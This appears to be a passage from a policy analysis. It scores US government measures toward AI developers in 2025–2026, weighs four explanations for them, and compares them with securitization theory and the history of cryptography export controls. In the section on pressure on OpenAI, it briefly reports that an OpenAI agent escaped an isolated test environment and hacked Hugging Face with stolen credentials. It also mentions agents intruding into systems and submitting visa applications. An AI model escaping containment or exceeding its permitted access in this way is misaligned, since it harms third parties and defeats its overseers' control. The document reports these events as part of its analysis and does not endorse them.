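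Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures, may be the closest thing to a systematic dataset. Its entry *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) classifies the June export order by policy area, instrument and branch of government, and gives its dates. The database also logs cooperation, as in its entry *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Researchers could use these entries to count government measures, but they would have to judge hostility and trace the developers' responses themselves. The scores below are judgements of that kind.

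| Date | Act | First mover | Score | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments | White House | +2 | No |
| Jul 2023 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) begins investigating OpenAI | FTC | −2 | No public outcome |
| Oct 2023 | Biden orders developers to report safety tests | White House | −2 | Jan 2025 |
| Aug 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to government testing | Unclear | +2 | No; later renegotiated |
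| Jan 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | White House | +2 | No |
| Jul 2025 | Pentagon announces contracts with four developers | Pentagon | +3 | For Anthropic only |
| Aug 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children | States | −1 | No |
| Sep 2025 | California and Delaware warn OpenAI about ChatGPT's safety | States | −1 | No |
| 24 Feb 2026 | Hegseth threatens Anthropic with exclusion or compulsion | Pentagon | −2 | No; exclusion followed |
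| 26 Feb | Anthropic publicly refuses the Pentagon's terms | Pentagon | −1 | No |
| 27 Feb | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic | Pentagon | −3 | By a court |
| 27 Feb | OpenAI agrees to supply the Pentagon | Unclear | +3 | No |
| 3 Mar | Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Pentagon | −3 | Partly, by a court |
| 9 Mar | Anthropic sues | Pentagon | −2 | No |
| 5 May | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to testing | Unclear | +2 | No |
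| 2 Jun | Trump orders a voluntary testing programme | White House | +1 | No |
| 12 Jun | Commerce bars foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce | −3 | 30 Jun |
| 19 Jun | Trump says Anthropic is no longer a threat | White House | +1 | No |
| Late Jun | White House asks OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | White House | −1 | July |
| 26 Jun | OpenAI complies but objects publicly | White House | −1 | No |
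| 30 Jun | Commerce lifts its order; Anthropic promises early access | Commerce | +3 | No |
| 4 Aug | Developers accept an unpublished testing framework | White House | +2 | No |
| 1 Sep | Lutnick says Anthropic is "back on the right side" | Commerce | +1 | No |
| 3 Sep | Michael says Anthropic is still a supply-chain risk | Pentagon | −1 | No |
| 9 Sep | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | Senate | −2 | No |
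| 29 Sep | Six companies sign a voluntary safety accord | White House | +2 | No |
| 1 Oct | California subpoenas OpenAI | California | −2 | No |
| 9 Oct | White House task force demands full disclosure from Anthropic | White House | −1 | No |
| Mid-Oct | Eight states sue OpenAI | States | −2 | No |
| 14 Oct | FTC subpoenas Anthropic and OpenAI | FTC | −2 | No |
| 19 Oct | Michael endorses export controls on uncooperative developers | Pentagon | −1 | No |
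| 16 Nov | California sues OpenAI | California | −2 | No |
| 20 Nov | Michael again calls Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Pentagon | −1 | No |
| 3 Dec | Officials and six companies set dates for safety audits | White House | +2 | No |

Four of the eight acts before 2026 were hostile, compared with 17 of the 26 in 2026. These counts probably exaggerate the change, because the disputes of 2026 drew more press coverage and mild acts from earlier years are easier to miss. Severity is a better guide, and it also rose: no act before 2026 scored −3, but three acts in 2026 did, all within 15 weeks.

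The request to OpenAI scores only −1 because it had no legal force. It might score −3 if judged by its effect, because it delayed a public launch. The first-mover column also depends on the coding rules. Public authorities moved first in every exchange with a clear first mover, but counting an AI agent's hacking as its developer's move would change several of the autumn entries.

### The cooperative record

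Five developers had testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation by May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Developers often give the centre versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do. Sharing these versions takes more trust than issuing a friendly statement. Anthropic kept its agreement with the centre, which is part of the Commerce Department, while it was suing the Pentagon.

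Trump's tone changed before his government's policy did. On 19 June, while both of Anthropic's new models were still switched off, Axios (2026) asked him whether he considered the company or Amodei a threat to national security. "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe," he said. He had met Amodei at the G7 summit, found him "nice" and "smart", and thought Amodei had responded responsibly. But Trump did not rule out using the Defense Production Act, and the ban on Fable lasted another 11 days.

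Lutnick went further on 1 September, saying "We trust Anthropic" and explaining that the company had "done what we asked" (Curi 2026, *Lutnick*). Curi gives Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, much of the credit for repairing relations. Brown talked repeatedly with Lutnick and the national cyber director, and publicly praised Trump's support for data centres. Lutnick was treating trust as a reward for compliance, so Anthropic could lose it by refusing his next request.

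Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company reached an accord with President Trump on 29 September. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, they promised internal evaluations, outside audits and reviews by their boards. Trump called the standards "morally binding", but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that they seem to have no legal force. The meeting on 3 December did give the companies deadlines.

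### The Pentagon's renewed criticism

The Pentagon did not share Lutnick's view. Two days after his remark, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). A week later he told reporters that about 90 percent of the department's classified work had moved to other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports his claim that troops liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael had an interest in saying the switch had gone well.

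On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker (2026) quotes him complaining that its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those complaints go beyond the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that were at issue in the lawsuits. RedState had also reported that Anthropic's policy allowed weapons development, so either the terms had changed or he was overstating them. Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, objected to the timing because the shares were falling, and said the administration needed to "tighten up" its messaging.

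### Pressure on OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. It used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Hawley, a Republican, called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour, CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports. Iowa's attorney general led 15 states, including Texas and Utah, in seeking information about the attack, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

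California has asked a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. The eight-state suit instead concerns harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to children and other users.

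The states were already pressing OpenAI before the attack. WTOP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) describes how California and Delaware, which oversee OpenAI's nonprofit parent, spent months reviewing OpenAI's plans to restructure. The company dropped its first plan after talks with them and others. Its difficulties with the states therefore do not stem only from Washington's quarrel with Anthropic.

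### Four explanations

| Explanation | What other companies should experience | How other agencies should act | What should happen to hostile measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| General hardening | Similar measures | All become tougher | Few reversals |
| Quarrel with one company | Better treatment for similar conduct | Join in against that company | Few reversals unless it gives in |
| Divided government | Treatment that varies by agency | Differ at the same time | One agency relents while another does not |
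| Bargaining made public | The same demands once they have something officials want | Apply pressure to get something specific | Reversals after concessions |

Semafor took the request to OpenAI as confirmation that the administration had turned from a hands-off policy to intervention. The autumn investigations also suggest that relations hardened generally, especially since officials from both parties took part. But only Anthropic received a −3 measure, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI appear by name only in cooperative acts. Most of the autumn pressure also followed intrusions by AI agents, so the rise in incidents may explain it better than a change in attitude. Some developers wanted tougher rules themselves. OpenAI, for example, called for mandatory national regulation in September, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety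 warnings*.

A quarrel with one company explains the Pentagon dispute much better. By OpenAI's own account, its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. If the contracts say this, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for seeking limits close to those it accepted from OpenAI. Differences in wording and OpenAI's more deferential tone may partly explain the different treatment. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its role is to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". But a quarrel with Anthropic cannot explain why OpenAI was the main target in the autumn or why Lutnick made peace with Anthropic.

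Divisions within the government explain most of the conflicting signals since June. In mid-June, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic permanently, according to Mail.ru's *Хегсет* (2026). Within days, Trump was praising Amodei. Commerce then lifted its order while the Pentagon kept its designation, as one would expect from a divided government. In *AI #158*, TheZvi sees the same split in February, arguing that Trump's order to stop using Anthropic was meant to calm the dispute and that Hegseth went rogue by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. That reading is generous to Trump, who threatened the company with criminal consequences in the same post, but Hegseth's ban was much broader than Trump's order.

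The agencies' attitudes did change, however. Commerce imposed the most disruptive order of the year, yet less than three months later it was Anthropic's warmest supporter. Bargaining explains that change. Officials withdrew the order once Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and promised early access to new models. The limits on GPT-5.6 also ended after OpenAI cooperated with testing. In both cases officials eased restrictions after the company made concessions, which fits Jervis's spiral model better than his deterrence model.

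Bargaining explains the Pentagon's behaviour less well. Ending the contract would have been enough to warn other suppliers against refusing, but Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic. The department also has less reason to bargain now that it has replaced most of Anthropic's classified work. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael told The Information in October that Anthropic's return was not up for discussion.

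The task force that Trump announced in October will test whether these divisions last. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Michael, Hegseth and the FTC's chairman among its members. It has 120 days to make recommendations. Clayton wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" and is considering requiring all developers to report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* reports that the task force stated no penalties when it made its first demands, after Anthropic's agents had submitted incomplete visa applications. A reporting rule for all developers would be evidence that relations are hardening in general, while a separate deal with each company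 would look more like bargaining.

### Private threats and one-sided accounts

A table of public acts leaves out private threats. Techopedia relays a report that Lutnick called Altman to warn him against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval. Axios gave a milder account of their conversation. If the harsher account is right, the request to OpenAI came with a threat, and its score in the table is too low.

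Compliance out of fear is just as hard to detect. According to The Information, Altman told his staff that a limited release was the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible. This may have been a business calculation, but a chief executive who feared an export order could have said the same thing. Acts that look cooperative, including the testing agreements and the September accord, may therefore involve some coercion.

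Some events are known only from one side's account. Michael says that Anthropic refused to pull back Fable and was under export controls within two hours, which makes the controls look like a direct response to the refusal. Anthropic emphasizes how little evidence officials had shown it. The two sides also disagreed about whether they were still negotiating in early March. *Anthropic says the Pentagon's supply chain risk label* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amodei described productive talks over the previous several days, while Michael denied that any negotiation was active. Michael's email of 4 March said the two sides were "very close", which supports Amodei's description of those days, though the talks may have ended by the time Michael spoke.

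It is also unclear how much business Anthropic has lost. Michael dismissed claims that officials had told private companies to avoid Anthropic, calling them "rumors," according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’*. Microsoft said publicly that its lawyers had studied the designation and that it would keep offering Claude to customers outside the Pentagon. Smaller contractors may have quietly dropped Claude, whether or not officials told them to.

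## Why security status weakens restraint

The US government justified its harshest measures against AI developers on national security grounds. It used supply-chain laws and export controls, which let officials act faster and with less explanation than ordinary regulation would. Scholars of international relations have studied since the 1990s how an issue gains the security status that makes such measures acceptable.

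### How a technology becomes a security matter

The best-known account is *Security* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. They place public issues on a scale. Issues that governments ignore are at one end, and those they handle through ordinary debate and legislation are in the middle. An issue reaches the far end when people accept it as a threat to the survival of something they value, such as a state or its economy, and therefore tolerate measures that would normally break the rules. An official's claim that such a threat exists succeeds only if its audience, which might be a legislature, the voters or other officials, accepts it. For AI, the claim is usually that the technology is dangerous or that a rival country will gain a decisive advantage from it.

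People are easier to persuade when the speaker has authority and when delay seems fatal. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of advanced AI, adds that practical experience makes people more sceptical. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails may doubt that it is a weapon. Few people have watched a model break into a network, so most have little experience to weigh against an official's warning. The warning also becomes more convincing if models do acquire military abilities.

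An attack can rally the public behind the government within days. Epstein, Ho and colleagues report in *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court* that President George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51 to 86 percent in the week of the September 11 attacks. In a survey that autumn, large majorities supported every proposed anti-terrorism measure except holding suspects indefinitely without charge, so even a frightened public may refuse some measures.

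Once the audience accepts the threat, authority tends to pass to security agencies, because they have the relevant expertise and the classified information. Secrecy makes their decisions harder to check, since an outsider who has not seen the evidence cannot easily show that officials have exaggerated the threat. Legislators and judges also have good reasons to defer, because they know less than the agency does and may fear the blame if they overrule it and an attack follows.

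AI policy in 2026 followed much of this sequence. The director of the National Security Agency gained the power to decide which models count as covered frontier models, and the White House kept its testing framework secret. But officials do not have to persuade the public or Congress when an existing law is broad enough. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 using export powers that Congress had already granted.

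### Why emergency powers outlast emergencies

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the US government grew in jumps during the twentieth century, mainly in the two world wars and the Great Depression. After each crisis it gave up some of its new powers but kept more than it had held before, a pattern Higgs compared to a ratchet. New agencies and the businesses that benefit from them fight to survive, court rulings that approved the emergency measures remain, and the public gets used to a more active government.

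Higgs was more interested in governments' authority than in their spending. In 1917, for example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act to control commerce with Germany and its allies. President Franklin Roosevelt used the same law in March 1933, in peacetime, to close the country's banks. The Defense Production Act's powers to compel companies have likewise outlasted the Korean War.

Foreign investment offers a longer example. In 1987 the Reagan administration opposed the sale of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early Silicon Valley chipmaker, to Fujitsu because it saw Japan's chip industry as a threat. Fairchild called off the sale, and the next year Congress gave presidents the power to block foreign takeovers. Presidents kept that power after the fear of Japan faded. President Biden used it in January 2025 to stop Nippon Steel from buying US Steel, though President Trump let the deal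 through that June on conditions.

Higgs's argument is harder to prove for the overall size of government than for its legal authority. Populations aged and incomes rose over the same decades, and Sweden built a large state while staying out of both world wars. The US government also dismantled much of its wartime administration, ending most rationing in 1945 and most price controls in 1946. His claim about legal authority is the one that matters for AI. The Commerce Department lifted its order on Fable 5 but kept the power to issue another.

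### The spread of security review

*National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (Eichensehr and Hwang, 2023) examines how security powers spread to businesses far from defence. It focuses mainly on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments and can recommend that the president block them. The committee once concentrated on obvious cases, such as a foreign government investing in a defence contractor. In 2018 Congress extended the committee's reach to some minority stakes in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data, and to property near sensitive sites. Congress also made some filings compulsory.

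In 2019 the US committee that reviews foreign investment ordered a Chinese company to give up the dating app Grindr. It did not explain why, but reports suggested that it feared the Chinese government would obtain personal data about American officials. That fear was reasonable, since a spy could use such data for blackmail. But the case shows how far the idea of national security can stretch, because almost any popular app holds data that a foreign intelligence service could use.

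By 2009 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) had opened in-depth investigations into 37 of more than 1,800 filings, according to a count that Eichensehr and Hwang quote. In 2025 it investigated 114 of 207 full notices, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The comparison exaggerates the change, because companies can now submit many simple deals on a short form, so the full notices are more often for harder deals. Some companies also withdrew a notice and filed it again.

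Total filings with the committee, including the short forms, fell from 440 in 2022 to 347 in 2025, and the Treasury has begun testing a faster process for investors it already knows. The committee kept all its legal powers as its workload fell, much as Higgs would have expected.

Other governments adopted similar systems, partly because Washington urged them to. Britain intervened in deals on security grounds only 12 times between 2002 and 2020. Its government expected a law passed in 2021 to bring at least 1,000 notifications a year from 17 sectors, including AI.

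Eichensehr and Hwang describe how Congress repeatedly gave the executive wider powers in this case and pressed officials to use them. Because both parties wanted to counter China, rivalry between the parties and between the branches of government did little to restrain the process. Eichensehr and Hwang worry that officials may use a power less carefully when the legislature that should be watching them is urging them on, though they do not argue that the expansion was a mistake.

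### How judges respond

Eichensehr and Hwang outline three ways judges could respond as officials label more issues as national security matters. Judges could keep deferring, so that officials win in more areas. They could become sceptical of every security claim, or they could defer on subjects such as terrorism while questioning claims about investment and trade.

By 2023, courts had shown early signs of scepticism about the government's security claims. President Obama had ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell wind-farm businesses near a US Navy base. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls its unclassified evidence and let the company reply. Judges later blocked Trump's 2020 orders against the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat. They also suspended the blacklisting of two Chinese technology companies, Xiaomi and Luokung.

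More recent rulings have favoured the government. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit deferred to Hegseth over Anthropic. But Judge Lin had not deferred to him, so American courts have not settled on one of the three responses.

The best statistical evidence concerns war. In *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (2005), Epstein, Ho and colleagues tested the common belief that the US Supreme Court curtails rights when the country is under threat. They collected 3,344 civil rights and liberties cases from 1941 to 2001, 23 percent of them decided during a war. They matched wartime cases with peacetime cases that were similar in other ways, such as how conservative the Court was, how the lower court had ruled and how important the case was nationally.

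Epstein and colleagues found that, in cases unrelated to the war, people claiming a violation of their rights were about ten percentage points less likely to win during wartime. That is a large effect, since such claimants have won about 49 percent of the time since 1953. But they found no detectable effect in the 62 cases that arose from a war, such as disputes over the draft, protests and deportations. They suggest that justices in those cases ask whether Congress authorised what the government did, instead of weighing liberty against security.

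The second finding does not prove that judges treat security cases like any others. It rests on only 62 cases, and it compares war-related cases that the Court heard during the fighting with those it heard afterwards. If the justices deferred to the government equally in both periods, the comparison would show no effect. In cases involving the federal government between 1933 and 2007, justices were also about 8 percentage points more likely to side with the president during major wars than in peacetime.

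The effect of war on the Court's decisions can be brief. Levey (2013) studied decisions from 1994 to 2004 and found that the Court became more conservative on civil liberties and criminal appeals after September 11, but only in its 2001 and 2002 terms. The resulting precedents last longer, so Epstein and colleagues advise judges in ordinary cases to give less weight to legal principles that date from wartime.

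None of these studies covers companies in dispute with security agencies, so they are an uncertain guide to how a court would treat an AI developer. They suggest that judges could become more favourable to the government in AI cases about privacy or policing, even when no security agency is involved, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Loosening rules in order to win

Security status can also lead governments to relax their rules for companies. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Supporters of this view accept some risks to privacy and safety now because they expect a lasting lead, which would let their country write the rules later.

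American politicians made this case often in 2025. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without burdening developers with European-style rules. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that without it the country would lose the race to China.

Developers used the same argument when the White House asked for advice on its AI plan that March. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and said state rules could undermine national security. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic also cited China and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly. This shows that companies can also use the race with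 China to argue for more government involvement.

Abiri finds a similar pattern in China. When Beijing issued rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped a licensing requirement from the draft but kept security assessments and a duty to uphold "core socialist values". This removed an obstacle for Chinese companies while keeping the rules that protect the government's political control. Abiri acknowledges that he is inferring the motive, because Chinese officials deliberate in private.

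He argues that cutting safety rules for speed fails even as a security policy. Speed is worth a great deal only if it produces a durable lead, and he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. He also doubts that rules slow companies much, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and reviews of environmental regulation have generally found small effects on competitiveness. He expects poorly controlled models to make every country less safe, first through cyberattacks and disinformation, then by helping people build biological weapons, and eventually through systems that nobody can control. If two governments each cut safety rules for fear of the other, both could therefore end up worse off than if they had kept them, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

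Abiri's evidence on the shrinking gap is a good argument against promises of permanent dominance, but a weaker one against officials who want only a short lead, such as enough time to repair American software before rivals can match Mythos. The comparison with environmental rules is also loose, because a regulator can measure what comes out of a chimney, while experts disagree on how to measure a model's safety. A delay of several months also hurts a developer more when competitors release new models every few weeks.

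Governments can loosen rules by exemption as well as by repeal. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them. A company that sells a facial recognition system to the police has to follow the Act, but the Act does not apply if an intelligence agency is the only user of the same system. The exclusion is weak evidence of a race, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, but it still keeps some of the most dangerous uses of AI outside Europe's main AI law.

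### When governments coerce and when they loosen

Whether officials tighten their control of companies or relax it seems to depend on what they fear most.

| Main fear | Likely response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A rival country will get ahead | Relax the rules for domestic companies | Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order |
| A product will help attackers | Restrict the product | The export order on Fable 5 |
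| A supplier will refuse or fail the military | Coerce the supplier and remove its limits on government use | The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic |
| A foreign owner will obtain data or technology | Block the deal or impose conditions | The forced sale of Grindr |

This would explain why the US government changed course so quickly in 2026, when Mythos gave officials who had mostly feared China a reason to fear an American product.

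Politics also affects the choice. Relaxing a rule pleases companies immediately, while the harm may come later and fall on people who don't know they are at risk. Coercing a company turns it into an opponent that can fight in court, so officials usually need a specific danger to cite. Amazon's report on Fable's safeguards gave them such a danger.

Officials gain discretion when they have more power over companies or when fewer rules bind them. Governments can do both at once, as when the Pentagon coerced Anthropic in order to loosen the limits on military use of Claude.

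Developers who promote the security argument therefore risk having it used against them. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. In 2025 Anthropic and its competitors cited China when they asked for help. Such statements may have made it easier for officials to treat AI as a security matter when they later acted against Anthropic and OpenAI. But they were probably not decisive, because the abilities of Mythos would have alarmed officials anyway.

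### How well the theory holds up

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde leave aside whether a threat is real and study what happens when people accept that it is. Their theory can explain how officials gained exceptional powers, but it cannot show that the officials were wrong to use them. AI models in 2026 could find serious software flaws, and OpenAI's agents broke into real computer systems. A government that treated these events as ordinary product faults could respond too slowly. A better way to judge an emergency measure is to ask whether it targets the actual danger, when it ends and who outside the agency can review it.

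Security arguments can also fail, even with people who accept that the threat exists. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI regulation from the bill, despite the warnings about China. Many senators believed the US was in an AI race with China but did not think winning required blocking state laws, some of which protect children online.

Even when governments agree that AI is a security concern, they often respond with ordinary regulation. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) uses software to measure which terms tend to appear close together in official AI policy documents from the EU, the United States and China, dating from 2023 to 2025. All three governments wrote about safety and risk but connected these words to different things.

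In the EU documents, "safety" was most strongly linked to "health", and terms for product certification were central. The American documents linked safety to "robustness" and "reliability", and prominently featured sectors such as education, employment and finance. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most strongly linked to "stability", and the Chinese documents focused on generated content and how to label it. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things.

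Word patterns cannot show how officials behave. The study's American documents also include Biden's AI order, which Trump has since revoked, so the study is a better guide to the period before Mythos than to 2026. It still counts against a simple version of the theory, because certification and labelling are routine government tools that break no normal rules.

Some issues return from security to ordinary politics. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call this desecuritization and generally prefer it. In 2021 the US government took Xiaomi off its investment blacklist after the company won in court. Fable 5 went back on sale. These reversals helped individual companies but left the underlying powers in place. Governments much more rarely stop treating an entire technology as a security matter.

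The theory's most serious weakness is that it can seem to fit almost anything. A researcher can use securitization to explain why a government restricts AI companies or why it deregulates them. The theory is testable only if researchers specify in advance which response they expect. The pattern in the table provides such a prediction, which would be wrong if officials who mainly feared a product's misuse regularly made that product easier to obtain.

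Researchers also tend to choose famous cases of overreaction, which makes it look as if security status always weakens restraint. A fairer test would start with technologies that officials once treated as security matters, regardless of what happened later, including those whose controls the government relaxed.

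## Cryptography: a long conflict that ended mostly in relaxation

The US government once regulated cryptography as a weapon, then gave up most of those controls. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Longer keys are harder to guess because an eavesdropper has to try more numbers.

Until the 1970s almost all serious research on encryption took place inside intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first meeting to share a key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT soon turned the idea into a practical system, RSA, and online banking and shopping later relied on such methods. In *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*,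 a doctoral thesis that compares AI with cryptography, aerospace and biotechnology, Leung (2019) points out that none of the five had ties to the government's classified research. The NSA therefore had little hold over them.

### From warnings to voluntary review

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that presenting several encryption papers at its upcoming conference could break arms export law. The organisers went ahead, though some professors presented their graduate students' papers to ensure legal backing from their universities. The government did nothing. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that Meyer had given only his home address and that a Senate committee found he had acted on his own initiative. The letter is therefore weak evidence of an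 official campaign, but the researchers could not have known that.

In 1978 the Patent Office issued secrecy orders under a 1951 law that lets it forbid inventors to disclose an invention that a security agency considers dangerous. It sent them to George Davida, a University of Wisconsin professor who had designed an encryption device, and to engineers in Seattle who had designed a cheap voice scrambler. Davida faced two years in prison if he described his invention to anyone but federal agents. The office gave him no reasons, no end date and no way to appeal.

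Davida's university protested and the press took up both cases. Senator Warren Magnuson asked the government to give the Seattle inventors a hearing, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. Officials withdrew Davida's order in June and the scrambler order in October. The NSA had been divided over the scrambler from the start. Its operations staff wanted secrecy, while its code-makers thought it "too late to try to close the door", according to an internal account that a reader quoted in a comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021).

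The NSA also tried to influence research through funding. In 1980 its director, Bobby Ray Inman, told the National Science Foundation that publishing the results of projects proposed by Adleman and Rivest would harm national security, and suggested that they talk to the NSA about funding instead. Adleman was furious, and Inman phoned him to apologise. The foundation funded both men but required Adleman to give officials up to 60 days to review any results that might need classifying before he released them. MIT objected to that wording and negotiated a different version for Rivest.

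Inman also wanted a law to restrict cryptographic research, modelled on the one for atomic energy, but the idea had no political support. In 1981 a group of academics and the NSA's top lawyer agreed on a voluntary system instead. Researchers could send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the agency would explain any changes it wanted as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser. The author was free to ignore the outcome. Unlike the White House's AI testing framework of August 2026, this system had published rules.

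By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two. It resolved those concerns with the authors. Davida, the only member of the group to dissent, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, but it never did. The agency, by contrast, worried that voluntary review might miss a major breakthrough. In 1989 it asked Xerox to suppress a paper by Ralph Merkle, a researcher there. Xerox agreed, but a reviewer leaked the paper online and the NSA dropped its request.

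### Key lengths and the Clipper chip

Once companies began selling encryption, the government relied mainly on export law. The NSA had already influenced how strong commercial products were. When the government adopted an IBM design as its Data Encryption Standard in 1977, the agency had IBM cut the key by more than half, to 56 bits. Critics suspected that the NSA wanted to be able to break the standard. Changes to another part of the design also aroused suspicion, but they turned out to protect it against an attack that academics did not discover until about 1990.

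In the early 1990s, companies could easily export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number, so trying every 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work. In 1995 a French student broke a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape browser in about eight days.

Companies could not find out in advance whether a product would get a licence. According to Leung, officials often classified their reasons for refusing one, and there was no appeal. Many firms made a single weak version for every market to avoid the cost of making two. A rule about foreigners therefore left Americans with weaker products, much as the June 2026 order on Fable 5 cut off Anthropic's American customers.

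In April 1993 President Clinton proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. It would encrypt phone calls much more strongly than exportable products could, but the government would hold copies of the keys, which police could obtain with legal authorisation. Using the chip was voluntary, and Clinton promised to relax export rules for products that contained it.

All but two of the 320 public comments on the proposal were negative, and the Department of Energy also objected. Companies doubted that foreigners would buy a phone that American police could listen to. Civil liberties groups feared that the government would later make the system compulsory, and FBI files released in 1995 showed that the bureau did want this. A researcher at AT&T found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. The Justice Department bought 9,000 devices to start the market, but other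 buyers took fewer than 8,000. In 1996 the government tried a software version in which private companies would hold the keys, but that failed too.

### Zimmermann, Bernstein and Junger

Philip Zimmermann, a freelance programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and in 1993 federal prosecutors began investigating whether he had illegally exported a munition. Volunteers in several countries kept improving the program anyway. In 1995 MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

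Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley when officials told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995, arguing that the rule violated his freedom of speech. A district judge agreed that source code is speech. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one, holding that the licence requirement was an unlawful restraint on publishing. The court then withdrew that opinion so a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

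Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, sued for the right to post encryption programs on his course website. He lost in 1998, when a judge found that such programs mostly perform a function and express little. An appeals court reversed that decision in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may still have good enough reasons to regulate what the code does.

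### The transfer of 1996 and the relaxation of 2000

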